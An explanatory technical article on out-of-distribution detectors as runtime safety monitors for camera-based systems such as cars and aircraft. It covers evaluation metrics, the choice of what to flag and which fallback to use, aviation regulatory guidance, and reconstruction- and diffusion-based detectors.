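# Out-of-distribution detectors as runtime monitors for AI systems

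## What a runtime out-of-distribution monitor is

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much an input differs from an AI model's training data. A runtime monitor watches a deployed system as it operates and can flag, block or replace what the system does. A runtime OOD monitor uses a detector's score to raise an alarm when an input is too far from the training data, so that a person or a safer procedure can take over. Much of the research concerns machines that can hurt people when they misread a scene, such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones. The clearest examples involve cameras.

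### A camera meets fog

An object detector is a model that draws labelled boxes around the cars and people in a camera image. If it learned only from pictures of clear days, how badly it does in fog depends a great deal on how thick the fog is. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime driving images and ran them, unchanged, on images of bad weather and darkness from a different collection. They measured mean average precision, a standard score that drops when a detector misses objects, reports ones that aren't there or mislabels them. The score fell by 50 to 63% at night, 19 to 35% in rain and 16 to 24% in snow. In fog it fell by at most 3%, even though none of the five had trained on foggy images.

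Dense fog can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs to simulate specific visibility distances. They asked five small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to name the object inside a red box from four options. One of the models, Qwen3-VL-2B, was right 99% of the time on the clean photographs and 97% at 62.5 metres of visibility. Its accuracy fell to 38% at 7.8 metres and to 25% at 3.9 metres, which is what guessing would give.

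The model's confidence barely fell as its accuracy dropped. At 1.95 metres, where the picture held no useful information, it still gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.81, and when asked for a confidence figure it gave 90 out of 100. A uniform grey image with a red box drawn on it produced much the same numbers. Three of the other four models also kept a high internal confidence after losing their accuracy. The fifth, SmolVLM2, had low confidence throughout, and its confidence fell along with its accuracy. The exact figures will not carry over to a car, because the models are small, the fog is synthetic, and the distances in metres rely on an estimate of how far away things were in each photograph. The gap between accuracy and confidence does not depend on that estimate.

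One remedy is to let the model decline to answer, but how often it does so can depend heavily on the form of the question. Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". It worked rather well on the four-way question, where the four confident models picked it 85 to 97% of the time at a visibility of 7.8 metres. When the question about the same object took a yes-or-no form, those models used the option at most 10% of the time at the same visibility. This dependence makes the option a weak safeguard, which is a good part of the case for a separate check.

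Part of the reason for misplaced confidence lies in how a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes, usually produces its probabilities. It first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$, and then converts the scores with the softmax function:

$$\sigma(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw scores of 8, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.997. Scores of −2, −8 and −9 give the same result, because only the differences between scores count. So an input that fits every class poorly can get as much confidence as one that fits a class well. The probabilities also have to add up to one over the classes the model knows, which leaves no probability for "none of these". In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000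 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the classifier assigned some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

A probability distribution describes how likely each possible case is. For a model that learns from labelled examples, a case is an input $x$ (such as an image) together with its correct label $y$ (such as "car"). The training data are a sample from some distribution $P_{\text{train}}(x, y)$. A new case is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution otherwise.

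The definition is hard to apply because a detector has only a sample from the distribution, and must estimate from it what else the same source could have produced. Whether a slightly hazy morning belongs with the clear days is partly a matter of judgement, and Cheng and colleagues concede that machine learning defines "out-of-distribution" ambiguously.

Inputs can depart from the training data in two main ways. In covariate shift, the same things look different. *Covariate* is a statistician's word for an input variable, and in the formal version, which *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) sets out, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays put:

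$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, so a car at night is still labelled a car. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that had no examples in training, so $P_{\text{train}}(y) = 0$ for its true label. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, with night driving as an example of covariate shift and a bicycle, shown to a model that has no such category, as an example of semantic shift. Real inputs can shift along both axes at once. Very dense fog also does not fit the definition of covariate shift well. When the image is a grey rectangle, the label no longer follows from the picture, so the relation between input and label has not quite stayed the same.

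*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists sources of covariate shift besides weather, including cameras that blur, sensor mountings that work loose and vibrate, a software module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain.

The two shifts call for different responses. If fog or a dirty lens degrades an image, software can sometimes clean it up, or a second sensor can fill in. Neither helps with a new class, because if a dog crosses the road in front of a model that has no category for dogs, a sharper picture will not produce the right answer. The dog example comes from *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024). Their terms differ slightly from the usual ones, in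 that they call unknown classes "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known classes in odd forms, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the model was trained in summer.

### From input to fallback

The input, say one camera frame, goes to the monitored model, the one whose behaviour the monitor watches, and the model returns its boxes. The frame also goes to the detector, which computes an anomaly score $s(x)$, a number that rises as the frame looks less like the training data. The monitor compares this score with a threshold $\tau$, which the engineers chose beforehand:

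$$\text{alarm if } s(x) > \tau, \qquad \text{no alarm otherwise}$$

An alarm triggers a fallback, the safer behaviour that takes over from the model's normal output. Suppose that clear frames mostly score between 1 and 3 and the threshold is 4. A hazy frame scores 2.8 and the car drives on. A frame of dense fog scores 9, the alarm goes off, and the car slows down and asks the driver to take the wheel. (Some papers, *ImageNet-OOD* among them, write the rule the other way round, so that a high score means a familiar input.)

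Other fallbacks include refusing to answer, sending the case to a person for review and switching to a simpler controller. Ferreira and colleagues observe that machines that steer by camera usually default to handing control to a human or braking hard. Handing over control is hazardous when there is little time to react, and braking hard is hazardous on a motorway.

The detector need not look at the frame itself. Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors that stand apart from the model by the place where they look:

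- Inputs. The detector examines the raw image and can reject it before the model does anything with it. It needs no access to the model, which makes it easy to build separately, but for the same reason it has no information about what this particular model finds hard.
- Internal activations. These are the numbers that a neural network computes in its hidden layers on the way to an answer. They reflect what the model made of the input, though researchers have not settled which layer to use, and reading many layers costs computing time.
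- Outputs. The detector uses the model's answers and confidence, or checks whether successive answers make sense together. A pedestrian who appears, vanishes and reappears over three frames of video probably points to a mistake. Outputs are cheap to read and carry less detail than the layers before them.

A monitor has to work quickly at every step. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a camera system that processes ten frames a second. A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers three metres between frames, so it travels thirty metres while a monitor waits ten frames to be sure.

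Late alarms are central to a current investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added a "degradation detection system" to recognise when the cameras see poorly and warn the driver. This has the same role as an OOD detector, though the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, does not call it one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis was that a later update to the system might have affected three of the nine. In July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after the obscurity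 first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. The agency also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise.

### How monitoring differs from testing

Before deployment, engineers run a model on cases whose correct answers they know and count its mistakes. Mahin and colleagues did this and found that, averaged over hundreds of images, these detectors lose half their accuracy or more in darkness. A monitor has a narrower and in some ways harder job, because it must decide within a fraction of a second whether to trust the model on a single frame. As Cheng and colleagues point out, nobody can tell the system at that moment whether there really is a pedestrian ahead, so the monitor can detect errors only indirectly, from signs that tend to accompany them, such as unfamiliar input.

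Testing and runtime monitoring cannot replace each other. No test set covers everything a car will meet on an open road. Hodge and colleagues place monitoring after independent verification of the model, as a continuing check that the assumptions behind the tests still hold in use.

### Counting the mistakes

To evaluate a monitor, evaluators divide cases into positives, which it should catch, and negatives, which it should let through. They have to choose which cases count as positives, because unfamiliar inputs and model errors only partly overlap. The monitor can then fail in two ways. It can raise an alarm on a negative, which is a false alarm, or raise none on a positive, which is a miss.

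A hypothetical trial has 100 frames of dense fog and 1,000 clear frames. At a certain threshold, the monitor raises an alarm on 90 of the foggy frames and 50 of the clear ones. Its true positive rate, the share of positives (here, foggy frames) it catches, is 90%, and the other ten foggy frames are misses. Its false positive rate, the share of negatives (clear frames) on which it raises an alarm, is 5%. Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so misses become rarer and false alarms more common.

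Because both rates depend on the threshold, researchers often report a figure that does not. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) takes its name from a graph that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It has a simpler reading as the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting half:

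$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{+} > s_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{+} = s_{-})$$

If three clear frames score 1, 2 and 3 and two foggy frames score 3 and 5, there are six pairs of one clear and one foggy frame. The foggy frame scores higher in five pairs and ties in the sixth. Counting the tie as half gives 5.5/6, or about 0.92. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5 on average.

Fauzan and Surya used the same measure, AUROC, to test whether low confidence identifies a model's wrong answers. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the AUROC was 0.98 at 62.5 metres of visibility, 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres. Low confidence was an excellent warning sign in thin fog, where the model made few errors, but almost useless in thick fog, where it made most of them.

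A second common figure, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, uses a single threshold. Evaluators lower the threshold until the monitor catches 95% of the positives, then report the share of negatives that also trigger an alarm. If a monitor that catches 95 of the 100 foggy frames also flags 120 of the 1,000 clear ones, the figure is 12%. Lower is better. Papers differ in which group they count as positive. When familiar inputs are the positives, the same name refers to the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Ferreira and colleagues count rejected bad inputs as true positives, and they list the reverse measure, the share of bad inputs that a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of the good ones.

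Hodge and colleagues describe developers using detectors to help choose between versions of a model and to trigger retraining. Once a detector's score affects these choices, it comes under optimisation pressure, meaning the process tends to favour whatever scores well, including cases the detector gets wrong.

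## Deciding what the monitor should catch and what an alarm should do

Before choosing a detector, the builder of a monitor has to decide which cases should raise an alarm. Three answers are common: conditions that the system's designers ruled out, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs that the model gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three and traces them to research communities that had worked largely in isolation. The choice matters because a monitor that detects one of these kinds of cases perfectly can be bad at detecting another.

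### Three things to catch

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Dario and colleagues studied a model that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera during landing. Their ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a cone-shaped approach region. The region's limits include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way, so an aircraft that rolls 15 degrees has left the ODD. Position and motion sensors can detect this without the picture, and engineers can verify the check because it is an explicit rule.

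Dario and colleagues use "OOD" more narrowly than usual, for unfamiliar inputs that still satisfy the ODD. In this sense, OOD inputs reveal gaps in the training data. For example, a clear-day landing at a snow-covered airfield would be OOD if every training picture showed green or brown ground.

Out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs are the ones on which this particular model is wrong, whether or not they look unfamiliar. The term comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the model's scope is

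$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

and a perfect OMS monitor would raise an alarm on everything outside it. An ordinary picture of a runway is out of scope if the model draws its box around a parallel taxiway. The scope depends on the model's weights, so it changes whenever somebody retrains the model, even if the ODD stays the same.

Hodge and colleagues make a similar division with a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the system's ODD. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD but appears in only a few training images. The model may also fail to learn some sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The rare sign is technically in-distribution because it occurs in the training data, but a detector that scores inputs by their rarity would probably flag it.

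In practice, training data can also fall outside the ODD, even when engineers collect the data to represent it. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 training images against their approach region, only 7,868 (64%) were inside. They removed the rest before training. A detector fitted to the full set would have learned to treat many forbidden approaches as normal.

The available sensors also affect which monitor can catch which problem. Fog is outside the landing system's written ODD, but the data set recorded only the aircraft's position, its attitude and the approximate time of day. The ODD monitor therefore could not check the weather, and the OOD detector had to detect fog from the image.

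### Errors on familiar inputs

Unfamiliarity and error combine in four ways, and an OOD detector gives the desired result in two of them.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | No alarm, as desired | No alarm: the error gets through |
| Unfamiliar input | An unnecessary alarm | An alarm, as desired |

Models are often right on unfamiliar inputs. The object detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested did almost as well in fog as on clear days, so an alarm on every foggy frame would have interrupted them many times when they were working correctly. Models also make mistakes on familiar inputs. One image classifier that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

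Adversarial attacks are harder to classify. An attacker alters an image, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Dario and colleagues count the resulting failures as errors on in-distribution inputs, while Guérin and colleagues count attacked images as OOD. (Guérin is an author of both papers.) A specification that requires only "OOD detection" therefore doesn't establish whether the monitor should catch attacks.

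Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector to find out how much protection a good one gives against errors. They took three standard collections of small labelled images and paired each with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets contained unfamiliar classes, three contained test images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained images altered by adversarial attacks. They used two neural networks for each of the 27 pairings, giving 54 scenarios. Since the researchers knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those images and count how many of the network's errors it caught.

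With unfamiliar classes, a detector that made no mistakes in identifying out-of-distribution images still caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario. It caught a smaller share on the altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

These figures probably overstate how much safety the detector would add in use, because real systems may receive unfamiliar inputs much less often than in these tests. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and on every input from an unfamiliar class. In a test with 10,000 of each, the model makes 10,500 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of them, or 95%. If the model instead receives 100 unfamiliar inputs and 10,000 familiar ones, it makes 600 errors, and the same detector catches 100, or 17%.

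OOD results can also mislead someone choosing between monitors. Guérin and colleagues compared six published monitors across the 54 scenarios and found that those best at flagging OOD images were not always best at flagging errors. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but had no similar lead in catching OOD images. They advise judging monitors by the errors they catch and including OOD images in the test.

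### Leaving the model's mistakes out of the fit

What a monitor should catch also affects how to fit it. Most monitors learn what is normal from the model's whole training set, which makes sense if the aim is to recognise the training distribution. But if the aim is to catch the model's errors, the training images that the model gets wrong are examples of what the monitor should reject.

For each class, Outside-the-Box collects the network's internal activations on the training images and draws the smallest box that contains them all. The monitor raises an alarm when an input's activations fall outside the box. Misclassified training images tend to be outliers, and one outlier can stretch the box a long way. If an activation lies between 2 and 5 for every correctly classified image but is 11 for one misclassified image, the box runs from 2 to 11. The monitor then accepts a value of 8, although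 no training image came near it.

When Guérin and colleagues left out the misclassified images, the average share of errors that the monitor caught rose from 0.75 to 0.77. The share of its alarms that pointed to real errors fell slightly but still rounded to 0.68. The gain is small but consistent across the scenarios, and the only extra work is running the model once over its training data. They tested the step only on this monitor, which needs no threshold. They expect it to help set thresholds for other monitors too, but this is a conjecture. Dario and colleagues took the same step when they fitted the box-based monitor for their runway model.

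### The case for checking inputs anyway

There is a fairly good case for checking only whether an input is unfamiliar, even if errors are what matter. Knowing whether an input lies within a model's scope requires the correct answer, and Dario and colleagues accept that this makes the scope purely theoretical. Guérin and colleagues point out that labelled test sets supply the correct answers. But those sets cover only conditions that somebody thought to collect, and much of the reason for having a monitor is to deal with conditions that nobody anticipated.

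A check on the input needs only normal data, not a list of the model's errors. If a new version of the model learns from the same data, the old check still applies. The check can also run before the model does, so it can block a bad image before the model produces an output that another component might use.

An input that disrupts a model can also disrupt its internal activations, making a monitor that reads those activations less reliable. In the runway experiment, such a monitor caught far fewer errors on heavily blurred and noisy images than a simple check on the images did.

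Each side has a point about a different stage of the work. At test time, when the correct answers are available, a monitor should be judged by how well it catches the system's errors. At runtime those answers are missing, and the unfamiliarity of an input is one of the few warning signs that a system can compute. Guérin and colleagues undermine only the use of a high OOD score as proof of safety.

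Dario and colleagues use all three kinds of check, in series:

1. The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the written limits.
2. The OOD monitor measures the picture's brightness, colour saturation, irregularity and quantity of edges, and rejects it if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training images.
3. The model looks for the runway.
4. The OMS monitor examines the model's internal activations and decides whether to accept its answer.

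The ODD and OOD checks come first because they do not need the model's output. They also remove the plainly strange images, and the OMS monitor is more reliable on the more ordinary ones that remain. But an alarm at any stage rejects the image, so each extra check adds false alarms. Dario and colleagues judged that their monitors rejected too many good outputs for use in a safety-critical system.

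Separate checks also make an alarm easier to interpret. An ODD alarm identifies which limit was broken, such as the limit on roll, which a pilot can correct. An extreme brightness reading suggests a problem with the light or the camera. An alarm from the model's activations is more ambiguous, because the image may be unusual or the model may be misreading an ordinary one. For that reason, Dario and colleagues want to reserve the name "OOD monitor" for checks on the input, although most researchers also use it for checks on activations.

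### Choosing a fallback

A monitor protects people only if the system does something useful after an alarm. Hodge and colleagues make this part of the plan for deployment, which should lay down the immediate action, a way to assess how serious the alert is, and the steps to put the cause right. The immediate action usually takes one of four forms:

- Reject the output. This takes almost no time, but the system must be able to manage without the answer. A car that has followed a pedestrian through twenty frames can skip the next one. After a second or two of rejected frames it is driving blind.
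- Slow down. This takes several seconds and gives every other response more time. It does not help an aircraft much, because an aircraft has to keep flying.
- Switch to a simpler controller. The switch can be very quick. It helps only if the simpler controller does not depend on whatever set off the alarm, so one that steers by the same fogged camera is no use.
- Ask a person. People can handle situations that no designer foresaw, but they need time to notice the alarm, understand it and act.

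A fallback has to finish before the harm occurs. If $t_{\text{alarm}}$ is the time from the start of the problem to the alarm, $t_{\text{fallback}}$ the time the response needs, and $t_{\text{hazard}}$ the time from the start of the problem to the harm, then

$$t_{\text{alarm}} + t_{\text{fallback}} < t_{\text{hazard}}$$

Suppose a car drives into fog at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), and a stopped lorry that the model cannot see is 100 metres ahead. The monitor takes one second to raise the alarm, which leaves 70 metres. Stopping from speed $v$ at a constant deceleration $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, stops the car in 56 metres and avoids the crash. Gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, would take 150 metres, so the car would hit the lorry. It would also hit the lorry if the alarm handed control to a driver who needed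 five seconds to take over, because the car travels 150 metres in that time.

At half the speed, gentle braking is safe because it takes 38 of the remaining 85 metres. The handover still fails, because the driver takes control 10 metres from the lorry and even hard braking needs 14 metres. On these assumptions, a car should start braking when it alerts its driver to take over.

The time available to respond to an alarm can vary widely within a single ODD. An airliner approaching at a typical 140 knots is about 77 seconds from the runway when it is 3 nautical miles out, which should be enough time to hand the landing to the pilots. At 0.08 nautical miles it is about two seconds away, which is too short for a handover, so the system needs a response it can begin by itself, such as an automatic climb.

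Designers can easily overrate a person as a fallback. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. People also need training, clear responsibility, timely alerts, and a way to override the system and recover. The agency suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. This is worth asking of any monitor, because most of the useful alarms will come during abnormal operations. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, an alert immediately before impact gave the driver no realistic chance to respond.

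Sometimes no fallback is safe. A surgical robot that stops halfway through a cut may injure the patient by stopping. The comparison to make is between the harm from trusting the model and the harm from the fallback. If $p$ is the probability that the model is wrong, given an alarm, the fallback is worth using when

$$p \times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{fallback}}$$

where $C_{\text{error}}$ is the expected harm from acting on a wrong output and $C_{\text{fallback}}$ is the expected harm from the fallback itself. With $p = 0.2$, an error cost of 10 and a fallback cost of 3, trusting the model costs 2 on average, so the fallback makes matters worse. If no available response passes this test, an alarm can leave a useful record but cannot prevent the harm.

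Engineers then have to address the problem earlier in the design. They can add a sensor that works on a different principle, or narrow the ODD so that the system never enters a situation without a safe fallback. For example, a drone's ODD might require a safe landing site within reach at all times. If neither is possible, there is a strong case against giving that step to the model.

### What EASA asks of a monitor

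European aviation guidance turns several of these choices into written objectives. The latest final version that EASA listed in September 2026 is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. In it, EASA asks applicants to design a system that can:

- indicate how much confidence to place in the model's output, on the basis of actual measurements or a quantified uncertainty;
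- monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution;
- monitor whether its outputs stay within specified performance limits;
- monitor whether confidence in those outputs stays at the specified level;
- record the results of this monitoring.

The objective for inputs covers both ODD and OOD monitoring. A roll of 9 degrees and a distance of 0.1 nautical miles are each within the landing system's limits, so a range check passes them. But the combination may be very rare in the training data, which a distribution check could catch. The objectives for outputs and confidence are closer to OMS monitoring. A model's own softmax probability would be a poor way to meet them because it can stay high when fog hides everything in the picture, as Fauzan and Surya found.

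EASA wants the recorded data to help operators monitor the safety of daily flights, developers detect whether inputs are drifting from what they assumed, and investigators reconstruct accidents. None of these objectives sets a minimum share of errors that a monitor must catch or a maximum rate of false alarms. EASA describes Issue 02 as usable but not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

EASA is developing firmer rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to incorporate this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*,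 that the agency was moving toward that step.

Issue 02 covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03, which would extend the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is present to take over, the system needs a fallback that it can complete alone.

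## Building a detector from reconstruction error

One way to get an anomaly score from normal data alone is to train a model to copy normal inputs under conditions that make copying difficult, then measure the distance between a new input and the model's copy of it. This distance is called the reconstruction error. A model trained only on images of clear roads should copy a new image of a clear road well and an image of a foggy road badly.

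### The autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that makes the copy in two stages. An encoder $f$ turns the input $x$, a list of $D$ numbers, into a much shorter list $z$, the code. A decoder $g$ turns the code into a full-length copy $\hat{x}$:

$$z = f(x), \qquad \hat{x} = g(z)$$

The short code acts as a bottleneck. A colour image of 200 by 66 pixels contains 39,600 numbers, while its code might contain a hundred. The code can't store every pixel, so the network can copy images well only by using regularities in the training data, such as the road usually being grey and at the bottom of the picture.

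Training goes as follows:

1. Engineers collect normal data, such as camera frames from clear days. The frames need no labels.
2. The encoder compresses each frame and the decoder rebuilds it.
3. The training algorithm computes the mean squared difference between the frame and its copy.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder slightly to reduce this difference, and goes through the data many times.
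5. The engineers freeze the weights.

At runtime, the same difference becomes the anomaly score:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Suppose a car reports the speeds of its two front wheels in metres a second. On a straight road the two speeds are nearly equal, so an autoencoder can compress them into their average and reconstruct both as that average. Readings of 20.0 and 20.2 give a code of 20.1 and a score of $(0.1^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 0.01$. If a wheel slips and the readings are 18 and 22, the code is 20 and the score is $(2^2 + 2^2)/2 = 4$. The score is high because the two readings differ, even though each is ordinary on its own.

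The same autoencoder would copy readings of 200 and 200 perfectly, although no ordinary car travels at 720 kilometres an hour. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) reports that real data can produce failures of this kind. The score is also not a probability, so an error of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance that something is wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors in reinforcement learning, warns against treating the score as a probability.

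### Variational and denoising autoencoders

A variational autoencoder makes the code partly random. For each input, the encoder produces a mean and a variance for every number in the code, and the decoder works from a random draw with that mean and variance. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\,\|x - g(z)\|^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the distribution of codes for the input $x$, and $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is the standard normal distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q(z \mid x)$ departs from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. The KL term pulls the codes of all the training inputs close together, and the random draws make the decoder give similar outputs for neighbouring codes. The score is still the reconstruction error, but it now varies from draw to draw,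 so a monitor either averages the score over several draws or decodes the mean of $q(z \mid x)$.

A denoising autoencoder learns to rebuild a clean input from a damaged one. During training, engineers add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each normal example $x$ to get a noised version $\tilde{x}$, and train the network $g$ to minimise $\|g(\tilde{x}) - x\|^2$. The network does not need a narrow code, because copying its input would reproduce the noise.

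There is an exact formula for the best possible denoiser. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, give it as

$$g^*(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x} + \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the probability density of the noised data, which is high where noised training examples are common. The gradient $\nabla \log p_\sigma$ points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. The optimal denoiser therefore moves each input towards more familiar values, and moves it further where the log density is steeper.

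The formula follows from the definition of the task. To minimise the expected squared error, the denoiser has to output the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced $\tilde{x}$, weighted by their probability. This average is $\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde{x}]$. The density of the noised data adds up the contributions of all clean inputs:

$$p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \int p(x)\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde{x};\, x, \sigma^2 I)\,dx$$

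Differentiating the Gaussian inside the integral with respect to $\tilde{x}$ multiplies it by $(x - \tilde{x})/\sigma^2$. Dividing the result by $p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$ turns the integral into an average over the possible clean inputs:

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde{x}] - \tilde{x}}{\sigma^2}$$

Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ and adding $\tilde{x}$ gives the formula for $g^*$.

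Suppose that normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 3, and that the noise has variance 1. The noised readings then have variance 4, and the gradient at $\tilde{x}$ is $-\tilde{x}/4$. The optimal denoiser shrinks every reading by a quarter, so it moves a fairly ordinary reading of 2 to 1.5 and a very unusual reading of 8 to 6. The squared corrections are 0.25 and 4.

This is why denoising error carries information about familiarity. A monitor can feed the unaltered input to the trained denoiser and use the size of the correction as its score:

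$$s(x) = \|g(x) - x\|^2 \approx \sigma^4\,\|\nabla \log p_\sigma(x)\|^2$$

The relation is approximate because a trained network only comes close to the optimal denoiser. The score reflects how steep the log density is, not how low the density is, so it can be zero midway between two clusters of normal data, where the density is low. Boney and colleagues used the score as a penalty that kept a planning algorithm close to familiar sequences of actions.

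### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a denoiser that works at many noise levels, from barely visible to overwhelming. Diffusion models are best known for generating images, which they do by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, turn one into a detector with a short procedure:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma_t$ and add noise of that size to the input, which gives $x_t = x + \sigma_t\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise.
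2. Pass $x_t$ and $\sigma_t$ through the network once to get a denoised copy.
3. Measure the distance between the copy and the original input.

$$s(x) = \|x - g(x_t, \sigma_t)\|$$

Wang and colleagues score the actions of simulated agents and use the scores to train the agents rather than to monitor them. They chose a diffusion model because normal behaviour often forms several separate clusters. Suppose half the drivers in the training data pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A model that assumes a single bell-shaped cluster centres it between the two routes, where the obstacle is. They think variational autoencoders tend to average behaviours like this, whereas a diffusion model can represent both routes and give the middle a high score.

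### Bottleneck and noise level

If the code is too long, the autoencoder can copy any input, even an unusual one. In the wheel example, a code of two numbers could store both speeds, and the slipping wheel would get a score of zero. If the code is too short, the network copies even normal inputs badly, and their scores are too high for unusual inputs to stand out. The builder can't choose the right length from normal data alone, because a longer code nearly always copies normal inputs better. Choosing it also takes some unfamiliar examples, separate from the ones in the final test.

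*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives this need for careful tuning as the reason researchers had come to favour other methods. In a diffusion model, noise replaces the bottleneck. It destroys part of the input, and the network has to fill in what is missing from what it learned in training. Engineers can change the amount of noise without retraining the network.

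With too little noise, the denoiser reconstructs every input almost exactly. For the earlier readings with variance 3, under noise of variance 1, the optimal denoiser's expected squared error is 4.56 for the reading of 8 and 0.81 for the reading of 2. Under noise of variance 0.03, the two errors are much closer, at 0.036 and 0.030, because most of the error comes from the noise itself.

Heavy noise causes a different problem with images. It erases details, so the network's reconstruction will differ from the original even when the original is normal. The 2022 detector therefore adds noise to each input at a range of levels and combines the errors. It outperformed both earlier reconstruction methods and the leading methods based on generative models. *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (2025) applies the same idea to a robot hand. Its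 detector draws several possible movements from the current position, adds noise to them at three levels, and averages how well the model denoises them. If the result is poor, the hand starts a recovery movement.

### Pixels or features

Averaging the error over all pixels gives each pixel the same weight, whatever it shows. If an obstacle covers 1% of an image and the squared error there is 0.25, the obstacle adds 0.0025 to the score. A slight haze with a squared error of 0.01 at every pixel adds 0.01, four times as much, although the obstacle may be far more dangerous. A heatmap that keeps a separate error for each region avoids this dilution.

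Another remedy is to compare features, the numbers a trained network computes from an image to represent what is in it. The choice of network matters a good deal. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks of the same design, one trained on a standard collection of labelled photographs and the other on much broader data. Using the second network's features raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 for detecting stray objects on the road, and from 0.92 to 1.00 for fog. The detector scores the density of the features and does not reconstruct anything, so the result supports using features learned from broad data in general, rather than reconstruction in particular.

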